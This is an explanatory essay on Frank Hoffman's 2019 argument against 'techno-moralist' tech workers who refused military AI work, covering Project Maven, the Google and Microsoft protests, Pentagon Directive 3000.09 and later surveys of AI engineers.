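# Frank G. Hoffman's essay on "techno-moralists" and military autonomy

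## What dispute did Hoffman's essay enter?

*The Hypocrisy of the Techno-Moralists in the Coming Age of Autonomy* is an essay by the American defence scholar Frank G. Hoffman, published on 6 March 2019 in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security. Hoffman argues that a minority of employees at large technology companies, whom he calls "techno-moralists", could appreciably harm US security by refusing on moral grounds to build artificial intelligence (AI) for the American military. He considers their stance naïve or hypocritical because he thinks it exposes soldiers, and possibly civilians, to greater danger while less scrupulous rivals continue to develop military AI.

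Hoffman is a retired Marine infantry officer and former Pentagon official. When the essay appeared he was a research fellow at the National Defense University, which the Defense Department runs for officers and officials. He is best known for his writing on hybrid warfare, in which an adversary mixes conventional force with irregular tactics, terrorism and crime. By his own account he also "played a role in writing" the Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy, which matters a little here because he cites it as evidence that America's military edge is eroding.

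In this debate, autonomy means a machine's capacity to choose among courses of action and carry them out without step-by-step human direction. A lethal autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. These are working definitions. Kraus (2026) points out in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that diplomats at the United Nations have discussed such weapons for over a decade without agreeing on what "autonomy" means. The employees whom Hoffman criticises were protesting about video-analysis software and a headset for infantry, not lethal autonomous weapons.

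### Project Maven

By 2017, American drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch. Allen (2017), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that a team of analysts working around the clock could analyze only a fraction of the data from a single drone. Much of their job was counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to hand part of this job to software. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), directed the team to start with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The team was to supply computer vision algorithms, which find and classify objects in images, and fit them into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. If that succeeded,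 similar tools would go to other parts of defence intelligence.

The team first had people label images by hand, more than 150,000 by December 2017, to train a neural network. The network then marked the objects it recognised in the footage. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the project, said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* that the immediate focus was 38 classes of object. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three, and said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

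Accounts differ on how well this worked. Allen wrote in December 2017 that the first algorithms had reached analysts in the fight against ISIS and were earning strong praise. But the journalist Katrina Manson, whose 2026 book on Maven draws on hundreds of interviews, reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), published in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she explained that the algorithm analyzed each still separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and that it picked up everything. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. Even so, according to Kraus's summary of the book, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. Manson's account deserves more weight than praise from the first few weeks because she had years of hindsight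 and sources inside the project.

Google won its part of the work in September 2017. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor wanted the company to provide the vision algorithms and a map display, a sort of Google Earth for war, on which operators could see what the algorithms had detected. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google tried to keep its role quiet by working through a third-party contractor.

### The protest at Google

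The contract became public in March 2018. Google said the military would use its technology for "non-offensive uses only", and Diane Greene, the head of its cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Many employees were not satisfied. Their open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, came out on 4 April 2018 (Hoffman misdates it to 2017). Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reproduced it in full. The letter opens with a sentence that Hoffman quoted a year later: "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signatories demanded that Pichai cancel the project immediately and that Google draft, publicise and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

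The signatories conceded that Greene's assurance eliminated "a narrow set of direct applications", but argued that the military could easily use the technology for those same applications once it had it. They did not accept the participation of Microsoft and Amazon as an excuse, and wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies to third parties. They also devoted a good part of the letter to commercial concerns, warning that Maven would damage Google's brand, public trust in the company and its ability to compete for talent.

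About 3,000 employees had signed by early April. The count had reached nearly 4,000 by May, when Gizmodo published *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018), and nearly a dozen people resigned. Hoffman puts the signatories at about five percent of the workforce, so he is right to call them a "minority".

Academics supported the employees in a second open letter, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars who want a ban on autonomous weapons. By 25 June 2018 the letter had 1,179 signatures, including those of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the linguist Noam Chomsky. The signatories discussed the military details more fully than the employees had. They argued that Maven implicated Google in targeted killing, including "signature strikes", in which the United States attacks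 people because of patterns of behaviour in surveillance footage rather than anything they are known to have done. More accurate image analysis, they argued, would not fix the practice's legal and moral problems. They also objected to an alliance between companies holding personal data from all over the world and "one country's military".

The scholars' most consequential claim was a prediction that commanders, as they came to rely on the algorithms, would be tempted to reduce human review or drop it. The Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board armed drones, and from there, the scholars argued, it was "just a short step" to drones that kill without supervision. They therefore asked Google to support a ban on autonomous weapons, an idea that 26 countries, including China, had by then endorsed in some form, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes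 Google's Involvement With Military*. Manson's reporting supports part of the worry. She told Hendrix that Maven's team was trying from the beginning to put AI on drones and perhaps on missiles, and she called the campaigners' concerns "well-founded". But she describes an early ambition, which does not establish that Google's software ever chose a target.

The employees had critics long before Hoffman. Cavanaugh, an Army major, wrote that shared interests gave Silicon Valley good reason to work with the military. He quoted the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler's line that societies make war the way they make wealth, which also opens Hoffman's essay. A former national security official was more sympathetic in Just Security's *Google Employees' Ire Over DoD's AI Work Shows Need to Bridge Tech*, and admired the letter's moral seriousness. But the official asked whether there was not an obligation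 to use AI if it could reduce human error in intelligence, and with it civilian casualties. The official also argued that people who disliked the drone war would do better to challenge the legal authorities that Congress had given the president after September 2001.

Google's managers at first stood by the contract, then reversed themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, contrasts this with the employees' weaker position today. On 1 June 2018 Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract. Work would continue until the 18-month term ended in March 2019, the month Hoffman's essay appeared. Hoffman's word "withdrew" is a little strong, because the company supplied algorithms to the end, including for operations in Afghanistan, and did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts. The contract was worth $9 million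 by one official's figure, or perhaps $15 million over the 18 months, as Bend Bulletin's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018) reported. That was small for a company with yearly revenue of $110 billion, but a Google official had expected the project to grow to $250 million a year.

Shortly afterwards Google published its AI principles, which ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. They also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technologies whose purpose goes against international law and human rights, and technologies likely to cause overall harm. In the same document the company said it would keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

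The principles gave the employees much less than they had asked for, which was no warfare technology of any kind, and might not have excluded Maven. The principal purpose of sorting video is not to injure people, but some drone crews rely on that kind of analysis to identify people for missile strikes, and whether this amounts to "directly facilitating" injury is debatable. Google applied the principles with some caution at first. That autumn it decided not to bid for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles and partly because it lacked the security clearances.

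### The protest at Microsoft

Microsoft bid for JEDI, and some of its employees published an open letter urging it to stop. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* quotes their answer to the objection that a competitor would take the contract instead. They would ask the competitor's workers to refuse too, because "a race to the bottom is not an ethical position".

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, set out the company's position in *Technology and the US military* on 26 October 2018. He wrote that the people who defend the United States should have the country's best technology, and that the military answers to civilian authorities. Smith acknowledged that AI raised serious questions, "including the ability of weapons to act autonomously", but thought that a company that left the market would lose influence over the answers. Employees who objected could ask to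 move to other work. MSPoweruser's *Despite employee objections, Microsoft confirm they will provide the US Military* reports that he was blunter at the Reagan National Defense Forum in December, where he said Microsoft would give the military "all the technology we create. Full stop".

By then the company had another Army contract. In November 2018 it won $479 million to develop the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a military version of its HoloLens headset, which lays digital images over the wearer's view of the world. The Army might buy as many as 100,000 headsets. Proposed functions included night vision, thermal imaging, monitoring of soldiers' vital signs and unspecified uses of AI.

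On 22 February 2019 a group of employees called on Smith and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to cancel the contract. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Demand Company End $480 Million Contract With US Army* printed their letter. The employees also demanded that Microsoft stop developing all weapons technologies, commit to this in a public policy, and appoint an independent ethics board with power to enforce that policy. The letter started with about 50 signatures and had more than 250 within days. Roughly one in 500 of the company's around 130,000 employees had signed, a far smaller share than at Google.

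The signatories accepted that Microsoft had long licensed technology to the armed forces, but they thought IVAS crossed a line because the Army's stated aim was "increased lethality" and because the headset would make war resemble a video game, distancing soldiers from bloodshed. They also argued that Smith's offer of a transfer came too late for engineers who had built HoloLens for architects, surgeons and games, and who learned only after the work was done that they had contributed to a military system.

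Nadella responded on 25 February, telling CNN that Microsoft had made "a principled decision" not to deny its technology to the elected institutions that protect democratic freedoms, according to Task & Purpose's *'We do not want to become war profiteers'*. He was arguing about who should decide what the military may buy, and did not address the engineers' complaint that no one had told them what they were building. Hoffman cites Nadella's answer alongside Smith's and a warning from Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, that the country would be "in trouble" if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. He writes that all three seem to understand the larger context better than the protesters do.

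### Video analysis, headsets and autonomous weapons

Hoffman's essay moves between Maven, the headset and "lethal robots," which raise different moral questions. Maven, as Google worked on it, marked objects in footage for an analyst. Its errors could mislead the people who decided on a strike, but the software did not make that decision. The headset gives information to a soldier who aims and fires a weapon. It may make the soldier deadlier, but the soldier still chooses whom to shoot. A lethal autonomous weapon selects the particular target itself after a human has switched it on.

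The borders are less firm than this suggests. Cukor himself spoke of increasing "the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", and an algorithm that recognises a vehicle for an analyst could do the same for a missile. Eaves (2018), in *Tech workers revolt*, observed that dual-use technology had made the definition of a weapon "murkier". C4ISRNET's *Microsoft workers thumbs down on heads-up displays for war* makes a similar point about IVAS, that the distinction between a sensor and a weapon becomes less clear once the Army describes the sensor's purpose as lethality.

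Still, neither the Google nor the Microsoft employees mentioned autonomous weapons in the letters that Hoffman quotes. The scholars raised the subject, predicting that Maven would lead to such weapons. The employees objected to helping with warfare at all, whether a human or a machine controlled the weapons. Hoffman tries to reassure them with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, but that policy gives little reassurance to an engineer who does not want to make human soldiers more lethal.

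## What does the essay argue, and does the charge of hypocrisy hold?

Hoffman does not lay his argument out formally, but it has five steps:

1. AI will greatly increase the fighting power of the armed forces that master it.
2. China and Russia are pursuing military AI with fewer scruples than the United States.
3. Pentagon policy already keeps humans in charge of lethal force.
4. Denying the Pentagon AI would mean longer wars, more suffering and more danger for American troops.
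5. People who refuse to help therefore share responsibility for those harms, and are "either naïve or hypocritical".

Hoffman's argument is more qualified than his title suggests. He writes that a "headlong rush" to hand decisions to machines, with no thought for law or ethics, would not be in the national interest. He doubts that China can lead in AI over the long term, and he wants less hype from technology enthusiasts as well as less hypocrisy from techno-moralists. He is defending military AI under the Pentagon's existing rules, so his argument depends heavily on what those rules are.

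### Fighting power and less scrupulous rivals

Hoffman relies on forecasts for his claim about fighting power. He quotes Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who expects a "dramatic increase in fighting power" for militaries that successfully develop and use AI. He also lists tasks that AI could speed up or improve, including intelligence analysis, network defence, logistics and medical analysis, most of which don't involve choosing targets. Payne's forecast was reasonable, but it applies only to militaries that get the technology to work, and Maven's early record shows that this is hard.

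Stronger evidence came in June 2025, when Ukraine used small drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. AI made the raid more effective. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing radio contact and identify targets with onboard computer vision, but human operators still selected the final target groups.

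The benefit of full autonomy is less certain. Schieman (2016), in *Killer Robots*, argued that it offered no obvious advantage over human-supervised weapons, because autonomous systems are vulnerable to cyber and electronic attack and hard to keep within a commander's intent. Schieman was an Army strategist replying to three authors who thought ethical limits on autonomous weapons put American forces at risk. His point about electronic attack looks weaker since the war in Ukraine. A former Pentagon official writing in War on the Rocks argues that AI-enabled weapons have become necessary there because jamming disrupts remotely piloted drones.

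Hoffman shows that America's rivals are pursuing military autonomy. Russia had tried a robotic tank in combat, where it performed poorly but its makers learned from the trial. China was working on armed autonomous boats, and Chinese military theorists hoped to win what two scholars called "brain supremacy", an advantage in perceiving and deciding that would bring superiority on land, at sea and in the air. Hoffman's argument depends on these countries having fewer scruples than the United States, but none of this evidence shows that either does. A later Russian deployment gives his argument some support. In February 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved.

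This premise is also in tension with Hoffman's defence of Pentagon policy. Schieman was answering an argument, based on the same fear of unscrupulous enemies, that the Pentagon should loosen its policy on autonomous weapons. Hoffman thinks the United States can safely keep that policy. He does not explain why the Pentagon's scruples are safe but those of a few thousand engineers are not, especially if, as he believes, China is unlikely to overtake the United States.

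### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Hoffman writes that Directive 3000.09 "requires a human to decide when to use lethal force", except for autonomous cyber weapons and autonomous systems that target other autonomous systems. The directive contains no such requirement, which makes this the weakest part of his essay.

The version in force in 2019 was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), with administrative changes from 2017. Its main rule is that the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A commander can exercise judgment without choosing the target, by deciding to launch a weapon and where and for how long it may operate. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) gives two examples that predate the directive. Many navies defend their ships with guns that have an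 automatic mode. When more missiles are coming in than a person can handle, the operator switches it on and the computer picks targets and fires, although the operator can still stop it. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering missile that a person launches without selecting a particular radar. It searches for a certain type of radar and destroys it, whether it is on a military base or on top of a school.

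The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats said at the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the environment a weapon operates in. That is sensible, since shooting down a missile over open sea calls for less discrimination than finding an insurgent in a town. But Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic object that neither the 2012 version nor its successor makes clear what level is appropriate. An engineer cannot tell from the phrase which weapons it would rule out.

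The directive relies on procedure instead. Under the 2012 text three kinds of weapon needed only the Pentagon's ordinary approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- autonomous weapons that a human supervises, when they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack and do not select people as targets;
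- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic jamming, against equipment.

Anything else had to pass a senior review. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve the weapon before formal development and again before the military fielded it. They had to confirm, among other things, that the design allowed for appropriate human judgment, that the weapon would stop an attack or request instructions if it could not finish in the time its commander intended, and that lawyers had reviewed it. In cases of urgent need, the deputy secretary of defense could waive everything but the legal review. Lethal autonomous weapons were therefore allowed if they passed the review or received a waiver.

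Hoffman's two exceptions do not match the directive's text. The directive does exclude cyber weapons, along with mines, unguided munitions and unarmed vehicles, but it has no exception for systems that target other autonomous systems. He may have been thinking of the defensive weapons or the jammers. However, those are exempt whether or not the target is autonomous, and they are exempt from a review, not from a ban.

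Hoffman could have found the correct reading in the magazine that published him, where Schieman had explained in 2016 that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons and in fact sets out how to develop them. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the same point and adds that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. But plenty of people inside the Pentagon made the same mistake as Hoffman. The former official in War on the Rocks recalls that many colleagues believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, and Lawfare reports that some leaders treated the review as a barrier to developing them at all.

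Practice in 2019 was also closer to Hoffman's description than the written policy was. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that year that no weapon had yet needed to undergo the senior review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that would trigger it, or the department had waived it. Hoffman credits Robert Work and General Paul Selva with working to keep defence investments from crossing into lethal autonomy. If he is right, the restraint came partly from officials who would eventually leave.

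The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the new version "a clarification, not a major change", and the central standard did survive. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) differs from the earlier text mainly in these respects:

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewers | The same two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs at both stages | The vice chairman replaces the chairman; one of the two under secretaries changes between development and fielding; a working group advises them |
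| Defensive weapons exempt from review | Those protecting bases and crewed vehicles or ships | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and geographic area |
| AI | No separate rules | Must follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which include being able to shut down a system that misbehaves |
| Waiver for urgent need | Does not extend to the legal review | No such limit in the waiver clause, though a separate provision still requires legal reviews |

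The new version also explains that a "specific target group" means a particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, rather than a model of tank. The definition matters because a weapon that attacks only groups chosen by an operator counts as semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. Just Security points out that if a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear under the directive whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

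The policy is due to change again. On 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, President Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The Pentagon is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to build cheap unmanned systems quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027. Unmanned systems do not necessarily select their own targets. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon has not directly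 denied doing so.

So Hoffman's third premise is true only in a weak form. The policy keeps people responsible for the use of force and puts serious obstacles in the way of lethal autonomous weapons, but it does not guarantee that a human will make each decision to kill. The department can also waive or rewrite this internal policy after an engineer has handed over the software.

Hoffman also cites Pew polls as a reason to trust the military. He writes that the public trusts it over business leaders "to do the right thing with AI", by 80 to 45 percent. These figures seem to come from a different question, which does not mention AI. Pew regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in various groups to act in the public's best interests, and its results for the military and business leaders around that time were close to Hoffman's numbers. The figures probably show that Americans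 think well of their armed forces, but they are poor evidence of how people want the armed forces to use AI.

### The cost of refusing

Hoffman predicts that without AI the Pentagon would face protracted conflicts, "say in Syria", and would have to compensate with more troops and crewed equipment at a higher cost to the economy. He adds that defences in space, in cyberspace and against missiles would suffer. He cites no study or historical case. He mostly expects AI to help by making weapons more accurate and taking over dangerous jobs from soldiers.

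That mechanism is plausible. Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon office responsible for Directive 3000.09, notes that human soldiers kill unnecessarily out of rage, revenge and fatigue, and that a machine might do so less. But he also presents the opposing case, that a soldier may spare an enemy who seems about to surrender, while a machine would follow its programming. Software that is reliable in familiar conditions may fail outside them, and the algorithms of opposing armies might interact in unforeseen ways. Some people also fear that such weapons would make it too easy for political leaders to choose war. Horowitz considered these empirical questions on which evidence was hard to get, because the weapons mostly did not exist. Hoffman allows in his academic work that autonomy may lengthen wars, so his confidence in this passage is surprising.

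The bigger difficulty is scale. Hoffman describes what would happen if the Defense Department "was denied access" to AI, but no group of employees could have done that. His figure of five percent for the Google signatories is about right. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had roughly 85,000 employees at the end of March 2018. The 3,000 or so who had signed by early April were 3.5 percent of them, and the nearly 4,000 who had signed by May were 4.7 percent. Hoffman rightly observes that such people have influence beyond their numbers because their skills are scarce. Even so, they stopped the renewal of only one small Pentagon contract. To conclude that such refusals would lengthen wars, he has to assume that they would spread through the industry and that nobody else could do the work.

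### Is it hypocrisy?

A hypocrite professes a standard and breaches it. A naïve person doesn't understand how the world works. An inconsistent person applies a principle in one case but not in a similar one, perhaps without noticing. Someone can also live up to a standard faithfully and be wrong about the consequences, as a pacifist might be in expecting disarmament to prevent an invasion.

Hoffman at first leaves open whether the employees are naïve or hypocritical, but later writes that "their hypocrisy forces U.S. military members to take on more risk". In between, he discusses Chinese and Russian weapons and the Pentagon's policy, but he doesn't show that any employee broke a standard they professed. If he is right about the weapons and the policy, the employees misjudged the consequences of their refusal, which would make them naïve.

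Hoffman comes closest to describing hypocrisy when he discusses China. He complains that Google's AI principles did not rule out military work for China, and warns of a backlash if the AI community "consciously aids the Chinese military but not the Defense Department, for a profit". A company that did this after renouncing military work would be hypocritical. But Hoffman raises it only as a possibility and gives no example, and it is managers who decide what a company sells in China.

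Google's employees had protested about China too. In November 2018 a group of them published an open letter calling on Google to cancel Dragonfly, a censored search engine it was developing for the Chinese market. They wrote that they objected to technology that helps the powerful oppress the vulnerable, wherever it happens. Hoffman had reason to know about the dispute, because his essay cites *The Rift Between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon Is Economic, Not Moral* (Olney, 2019), in which Olney mentions that Google's work in China was continuing "despite employee protest". Some people may have signed the letter about Maven and worked contentedly on Dragonfly, but even they would not have broken a promise to stay out of the business of war, because a censored search engine is not a weapon.

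Nearly all of Hoffman's evidence is about harm, which does not show that anyone is a hypocrite. Suppose two engineers decline to write targeting software for the Pentagon. One refuses weapons work for any state. She may be wrong, and she may be dangerous to her country, but she does what she says. The other would take the same job from the Chinese military. He is a hypocrite if he has told his colleagues that building weapons is wrong, but not if he has told them that he objects to American foreign policy. The Pentagon loses the same software in each case, so the harm to American soldiers is the same whether or not the engineer is a hypocrite.

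In their letters, the employees asked their companies to give up warfare or weapons technology altogether, which puts them much nearer to the first engineer. Hoffman objects to the Microsoft employees' phrase "one country's government", as if they had forgotten which country they lived in. But the phrase fits people who would not want to make any government's army more lethal.

Hoffman hints at a better version of the charge when he remarks that an elite should not deny advanced tools to the "one percent" of Americans who serve in uniform. He might say that the employees enjoy the protection of the armed forces while refusing to help them. Many people would find that unfair, but it would be hypocritical only if the employees also held that everyone who benefits from defence must contribute to it with their own work, and they make no such claim in their letters.

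Hoffman's best reply is that refusing to build military AI can also harm people. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case he might have in mind. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close. He authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks the outcome might have been different with an AI system to combine the sensor feeds and flag contradictions between them. An engineer who declines to build that system cannot claim that the decision affects nobody else.

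Hoffman's argument shows that refusing to build a military tool has a moral downside, and that an objector should be able to explain why refusing is still justified. How serious the downside is depends on whether the tool works and whether someone else will build it. If another company takes the contract, soldiers lose little and Hoffman has less reason for alarm.

Ramos takes a position between Hoffman's opponents and the enthusiasts for autonomy. He wants machines to inform the decision to kill in ground combat but thinks it would be a mistake to let them make it. An engineer who agreed with him could build a warning system but refuse to build an autonomous weapon. The Google and Microsoft employees ruled out that choice by demanding an end to all warfare or weapons technology. Hoffman's case would have been stronger if he had challenged them on this instead of calling them hypocrites.

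## How did others reply, and what have later events shown?

The only clear published reply to Hoffman appears to be an article by the security scholar James Joyner and Matthew Bernius in the online magazine Defense One on 1 May 2019. Many others wrote about Silicon Valley and the Pentagon that year, but they were not responding to him.

### Joyner and Bernius on persuasion

Joyner and Bernius (2019), in *The Pentagon Is Flubbing Its Pitch to Silicon Valley*, quote Hoffman's warning alongside one from General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the intellectual property of American companies working in China would end up with the Chinese military. They expect both appeals to "fall on deaf ears". They argue that American tech culture has long been anti-militarist and globalist, and that by the mid-1970s some of its leading figures saw computers as tools of the counterculture.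 They add that immigrants founded or run many of the biggest companies, and that since conscription ended in 1973, most younger Americans have come to see war as something other people fight.

Joyner and Bernius support this with Gallup's polling on national pride. In 2018, 47 percent of Americans said they were "extremely proud" to be American, down from 70 percent in 2003. The figure was 39 percent for people with a degree and 52 percent for those without, and 23 percent for liberals and 65 percent for conservatives. Joyner and Bernius admit that no poll covered Silicon Valley itself, but they conjecture from its workers' education and politics that a "minuscule percentage" feel a strong affinity for America. That goes well beyond the data, since nearly a quarter of liberals chose "extremely proud" and people who chose a weaker answer may still be attached to their country.

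They advise dropping the patriotic appeal and telling engineers that the Chinese government will use these technologies to watch and oppress its people. They call this a "techno-moralist argument", applying Hoffman's pejorative term to their own appeal. They criticize his persuasiveness more than his ethics, since they never say whether the employees were right to refuse. They come closest when they recall that Dow Chemical kept making napalm during the Vietnam War out of patriotic duty, under a $5 million contract that probably cost the company billions in lost reputation and recruits. But that is a commercial warning, much like the one Google's employees gave about their company's brand.

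The advice is also a better reply to Dunford than to Hoffman. Engineers who fear Chinese surveillance have a reason not to work for Beijing, as Google's staff had already shown over Dragonfly, but that fear doesn't necessarily give them a reason to work for the Pentagon. When Joyner posted the article on his blog, Outside the Beltway, under the title *Pentagon Needs a New Pitch*, one reader objected that "it's not the sales pitch, it's the product". The reader imagined a Google engineer discovering that his technology had helped the CIA blow up a family at dinner by mistake.

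### Money or ethics

Hoffman was himself responding to Olney, the founder of a geospatial data start-up, who had argued in January 2019 that the rift was economic. Investors typically give a start-up no more than 18 months to begin earning revenue, and the Pentagon could take two years to get from a first conversation to a signed contract. Her company's first commercial market had 20,000 possible customers, while the Pentagon offered a couple of opportunities a year. She doubted that young people's morals were the obstacle, because the Stanford course she helped teach on technology and national security filled up every year.

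She read Google's behaviour in the same way. She accepted that an employee petition drove the decision to leave Maven, but she thought the company gave in because the contract was small and the revenue hardly justified the bad publicity. She did not believe Google would have pulled out of JEDI, the cloud contract, if it had thought it could beat the company that built the CIA's cloud. Hoffman granted her point about start-ups, but he saw "a morality play" at the large companies, which employ much of the talent.

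Olney's account of Maven is less purely economic than she suggests, since the publicity was bad only because employees had moral objections. The contract also may not have seemed so small to Google, given how much one official expected it to grow. Her explanation of JEDI is more convincing, although she was guessing at the company's motives.

Two Navy officers, Kuzma and Wester, had already challenged her on the ethics in *Economics Sure, but Don't Forget Ethics with Artificial Intelligence*. The Strategy Bridge published it on 5 March 2019, the day before Hoffman's essay appeared, so it is not a reply to him. They argued that Google's economic decision "sits atop an ethical decision" about whether AI experts should build products for war. If the engineers will not build something, the Pentagon cannot buy it on any terms, and Kuzma and Wester estimated that only a few thousand people in the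 world could lead new AI projects. Students at Stanford and other universities had told Google that they would not interview there unless it dropped Maven.

Kuzma and Wester shared Hoffman's worry about Russia and China but thought much more highly of the objectors. Engineers' hesitations "should be held in high esteem", they wrote, because they could help the military avoid the worst outcomes. They called Directive 3000.09 "a start, but only that", and pointed out that the USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner despite human involvement. They proposed that the Pentagon brief outside ethics advisers on current projects and give them the power to slow those projects, starting with uncontroversial work such as logistics and maintenance. This seems more likely to win over a sceptical engineer than Hoffman's assurance that the existing policy is sound.

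### Surveys of AI professionals

All these writers were guessing at what engineers thought. The best early evidence comes from a survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies and received 160 replies. Of those who replied, 38 percent felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40 percent felt neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. This supports Hoffman's description of the objectors as a minority. But the figures are rough because only 4 percent replied, and their views may have differed from those of the people who did not.

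The survey included an experiment that happened to resemble the dispute at Microsoft. Each respondent read about one hypothetical contract. Of the 19 who read about augmented reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle, 8 (42 percent) were willing to work on the project. Of the 21 who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 18 (86 percent) were willing. The groups were small, but the gap remained statistically significant when the researchers added respondents who had read about similar projects with allies.

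Forty percent of the positive respondents said a growing threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do Pentagon work, but only 9 percent of the negative ones did. Hoffman's argument about China and Russia therefore appeals mainly to people who already agree with him, as Joyner and Bernius expected. The answers also give some support to Joyner and Bernius's preference for a humanitarian appeal, since global benefit was the most popular reason for becoming more willing in both groups. However, the questionnaire used humanitarian relief as its example of global benefit and had no question about Chinese surveillance.

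Hoffman also thought that clear Pentagon policy "should reduce the concerns of AI engineers". Aiken and colleagues asked respondents about the AI ethics principles the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. Two-thirds were unfamiliar with them. Over half said the principles made no difference to their willingness, but nearly all the others became more willing, so policy can reassure some people.

Olney's explanation fits the engineers who were open to Pentagon work. They complained more about security clearances and under-resourced projects, while the negative respondents overwhelmingly cited discomfort with how the military would use their work. The survey can't settle why companies turn down contracts, which was Olney's main subject, because it covered staff and not the executives who make those decisions.

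A larger RAND Corporation survey in 2021 covered 1,178 software engineers, drawn from Silicon Valley companies, defence contractors and the graduates of leading computer science departments. Its response rate was even lower, at 1.1 percent. CSET later compared the two surveys, but it described its own as having 164 respondents and a 1.4 percent response rate, which is inconsistent with the original report. Most of RAND's respondents were comfortable with many kinds of military uses of AI, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised.

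RAND's other results suggest the industry is less anti-militarist than Joyner and Bernius believed. According to ExecutiveGov, more than 75 percent of each group considered Russia and China serious threats, and nearly 90 percent of participants thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. The results better support Joyner and Bernius's view that the industry is distant from the armed forces. Fewer than 2 percent of the Silicon Valley respondents had served, compared with almost 20 percent of those at defence contractors.

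Researchers, most of them academics, also distinguished between military uses. Zhang, Anderljung, Kahn and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked machine learning researchers in 2019 about colleagues doing military work. On a scale where −1 meant "somewhat oppose", the average was −1.3 for lethal autonomous weapons, −0.3 for surveillance and +0.5 for logistics. Of those who opposed work on such weapons, 75 percent said they would avoid it themselves and 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to. Survey answers are a weak guide to whether people would give up a salary. All three surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed since.

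### Maven and Google after the protest

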